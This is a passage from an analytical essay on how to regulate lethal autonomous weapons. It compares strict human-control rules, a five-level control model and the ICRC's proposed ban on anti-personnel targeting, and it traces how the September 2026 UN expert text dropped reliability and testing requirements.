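The strict rule permits a drone to pick out suspected fighters in a town if an operator approves each strike. A performance standard would let the drone attack by itself if it passed a test, but no existing test could show that it meets the standard, because examiners have no agreed answers on who is a fighter or how many civilian deaths a target justifies. Both rules therefore forbid autonomous attack here for now. The rules would differ only if somebody solved these problems, and people who object on grounds of dignity would still oppose the weapon.

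Neither rule prevents people from making terrible mistakes in such places. People made every decision in the Kabul strike, so a performance standard that tests only machines would not have applied.

In August 2026 nobody had confirmed the use of a weapon that selects and attacks people without human involvement, according to Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*. But Ukraine's armed forces believe Russia has attack drones that operate by themselves as they near the target. Ukrainian experts examined the wreck of one that killed three people at a petrol station in July. If a person chose the petrol station and the drone only steered itself there, the attack was not autonomous in the sense used here, and both rules would treat the choice of target as a human error or crime.

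### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, reject the idea of one formula for all these weapons. They wrote for ICRAC, the group of scholars that also published the scheme for sealed attack records. They consider it too permissive to locate human control in the planning of an attack, as the Netherlands had proposed, because the weapon may then choose targets that nobody knew about at launch. They also think that requiring the same control for every weapon is too restrictive for missile defence. Their model has five levels:

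1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The default is level 1 or 2, and level 5 is never acceptable. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules, which set the level of control for a given mission, place and way of operating. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that level 3 may be enough for targets that people have mapped in advance, or where a person has confirmed that no civilians or civilian objects are present. Level 4 may be enough for weapons such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which defend sites or vehicles with people in them.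 If a weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, that is a reason for more control.

These exceptions are narrow. The ship keeps its automatic gun, but the Harpy is forbidden even over empty sea because it operates at level 5. On the road with civilian traffic, an operator has to choose among the tanks the drone suggests. In an empty desert, the operator only has to approve the drone's choice, but a person still decides on each attack.

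Measured performance also doesn't affect which level a weapon qualifies for under the model. A gun that often mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles qualifies for level 4 as easily as one that never does. This is a weakness even by the model's own aims, because Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to act as a fail-safe, as well as to support accountability and keep moral decisions with people. Examiners can test the fail-safe by simulating wrong targets and recording how often the crew stops the gun in time. If the crew almost never does, level 4 offers little more protection than level 5.

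### Excluding human targets

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed two additions that distinguish autonomous weapons by type of target. The first would ban developing or using those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would restrict the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. The negotiating texts of 2025 had included this restriction, but the draft of July 2026 did not.

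The proposal would leave the first three weapons available and ban the fourth, regardless of its test results. One practical argument for drawing the line there is that testing becomes hardest at about that point. The line also doesn't depend on agreement about dignity.

However, the line does not separate safe weapons from dangerous ones. A drone designed to attack tanks has a permissible target profile even if it often hits lorries by mistake. The ICRC therefore also wanted to keep the draft's requirements on testing and reliability. Soldiers surrendering as they climb out of a tank could still die in an attack on it, because the drone targets the vehicle. The drone would also have to spare a civilian lorry full of ammunition, which a person could lawfully attack.

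### Two-tier schemes and the September 2026 text

Many states want a two-tier scheme that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Its effect depends on which weapons it bans. According to Digital Watch, a November 2024 version of the experts' text would have banned weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The July 2026 draft instead banned using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires, and included human control and reliability among the requirements for the rest.

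Performance could matter in both tiers. A weapon with erratic test results might fall under the ban because its effects are unpredictable, while one with consistent results would still have to be reliable enough for its task.

The text that the experts adopted on 4 September is much weaker. The table compares the July draft, as the ICRC describes it, with the adopted text. The description of the adopted text is based mainly on the chair's summary in the United Nations transcript and on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

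| Subject | July draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human judgement and control, with four practical measures | Control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, with measures for exercising them |
| Reliability | Adequately predictable and reliable identification, selection and engagement of targets | Removed |
| Explanation | Traceability and explainability | Removed, though people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
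| Testing | Testing and evaluation, including in realistic and variable conditions | Measures to reduce risk at various stages of the weapon's life |

The change in the first row matters because "human" naturally covers both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only the second in "control and human judgment". Under the latter wording, a government could argue that a limit built into the software counts as control.

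Shortly before the text was adopted, Türkiye said that the phrase created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. On this narrow reading, it made no legal difference that the chair had earlier moved human control from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, a change described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

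France later complained about gaps in the text, which suggests that little of the testing requirement survived. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft had also allowed only a human to change a weapon's mission parameters and required a way to deactivate the weapon.

The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats made many of the cuts in the last 15 hours of the talks. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays the Post's finding that they deleted wording on "predictable and reliable" operation. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) says they also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. The Ukrainian site InternetUA adds that a reference to ethical considerations was also removed. It says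 the Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed talks, who said smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) included a provision that states not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except in minimal numbers for training and countermeasures. The chair himself had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters on 3 September. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties.

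The last-minute deletions removed part of each approach. Reviewing selected targets is the most direct form of human control, and the reliability requirement was the closest the text came to a performance standard, although it had no threshold. Russia and the United States both argue that autonomous weapons can spare civilians, so it is awkward that they deleted the wording that would have made governments check. They may have had a better reason than avoiding the evidence, since the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms, apparently including these, as agreed or commonly understood. "Adequately reliable" is vague, but specifying a comparator and an error rate would fix that.

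The adopted text does not settle any of the four cases. A government could release the tank-hunting drone for two hours and call the time limit control, or it could insist on approval of each attack, and it could cite the same paragraph either way. The November conference left this ambiguity for later talks.

### Performance as a second condition

Stop Killer Robots holds that a weapon must be predictable and reliable for people to understand what it will do, and that this understanding is a key part of meaningful human control. On this view, the weapon has to pass a performance test, and a person still has to control its use.

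Applying this to the approval of each attack would correct a serious weakness of the simple human control rule, which would have permitted the reported use of Lavender. A second condition on the software's accuracy could have kept Lavender out of use.

The test should measure the software and the operator together. Suppose the software wrongly proposes attacks on 5% of civilian vehicles and a careful operator rejects 60% of those proposals. Together they wrongly attack 2%, the same share as the rested crew. If the operator is in a hurry and rejects only 20%, they wrongly attack 4%. A certificate for the pair would therefore have to specify how much time the operator gets for each decision.

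Requiring both conditions has two drawbacks. The drone still cannot fire when the enemy jams the link, however well it did in its tests. And an army whose software fails its tests may go back to untested crews without software, who may do worse. To avoid the second problem, the army would have to test its crews as well, and either retrain those who do worse than the rejected software or let them use it as an adviser.

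### Whether the exceptions would swallow the rule

Supporters of strict human control have good reason to fear exceptions, given the broad ones in the Pentagon's directive and the Senate committee's bill. The level 4 exception in Amoroso and Tamburrini's model could be abused similarly, because it depends on what the weapon protects. An army could claim that its tank-hunting drone defends a convoy ten kilometres behind it, and let the drone attack anything on the road that looks like a threat.

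The reply is that states would have to agree on each exception, so no army could invent its own. This would stop a government from adding exceptions, but not from interpreting an existing one broadly during a war. Other governments would find it hard to object, because they cannot see which level a drone was operating at.

A better defence is to define exceptions by features that outsiders can observe. If the exception covers only ship-mounted guns that fire at incoming missiles, an inspector can see that a drone doesn't qualify. Such an exception is hard to extend to other weapons, but it also doesn't exempt the tank-hunting drone.

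### Whether the default would block safer weapons

Supporters of performance standards object that a strict default keeps a better weapon out of use until diplomats agree on an exception. If the crews make 50 wrongful attacks a month, the drone would make 30, and negotiating an exception takes two years, the delay causes 480 more wrongful attacks.

Much of this loss is avoidable. If using the drone's software as an adviser cuts the crews' wrongful attacks to 35 a month, the loss falls to 120 attacks. The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears, but 120 attacks is still a serious loss, and the software cannot help a crew that has lost contact with its drone.

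States could reduce the delay by putting the exceptions in a technical annex that is easier to amend than the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. The procedure for weapons should not require consensus, because a state whose tanks the drone would target has a reason to block the exception regardless of the test results.

If exceptions are easier to add, they are also more likely to multiply until the rule restricts very little. Expiry dates would help prevent this. For example, an exception could lapse after five years unless independent investigators had examined a sample of the weapon's attacks and found that it still met the standard. Expiry would be most difficult during a war, when a country might leave the treaty rather than ground its drones. The treaty could copy the Ottawa Convention's limit on leaving during a war,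 although Ukraine's "suspension" of that convention shows that such a clause may achieve little.
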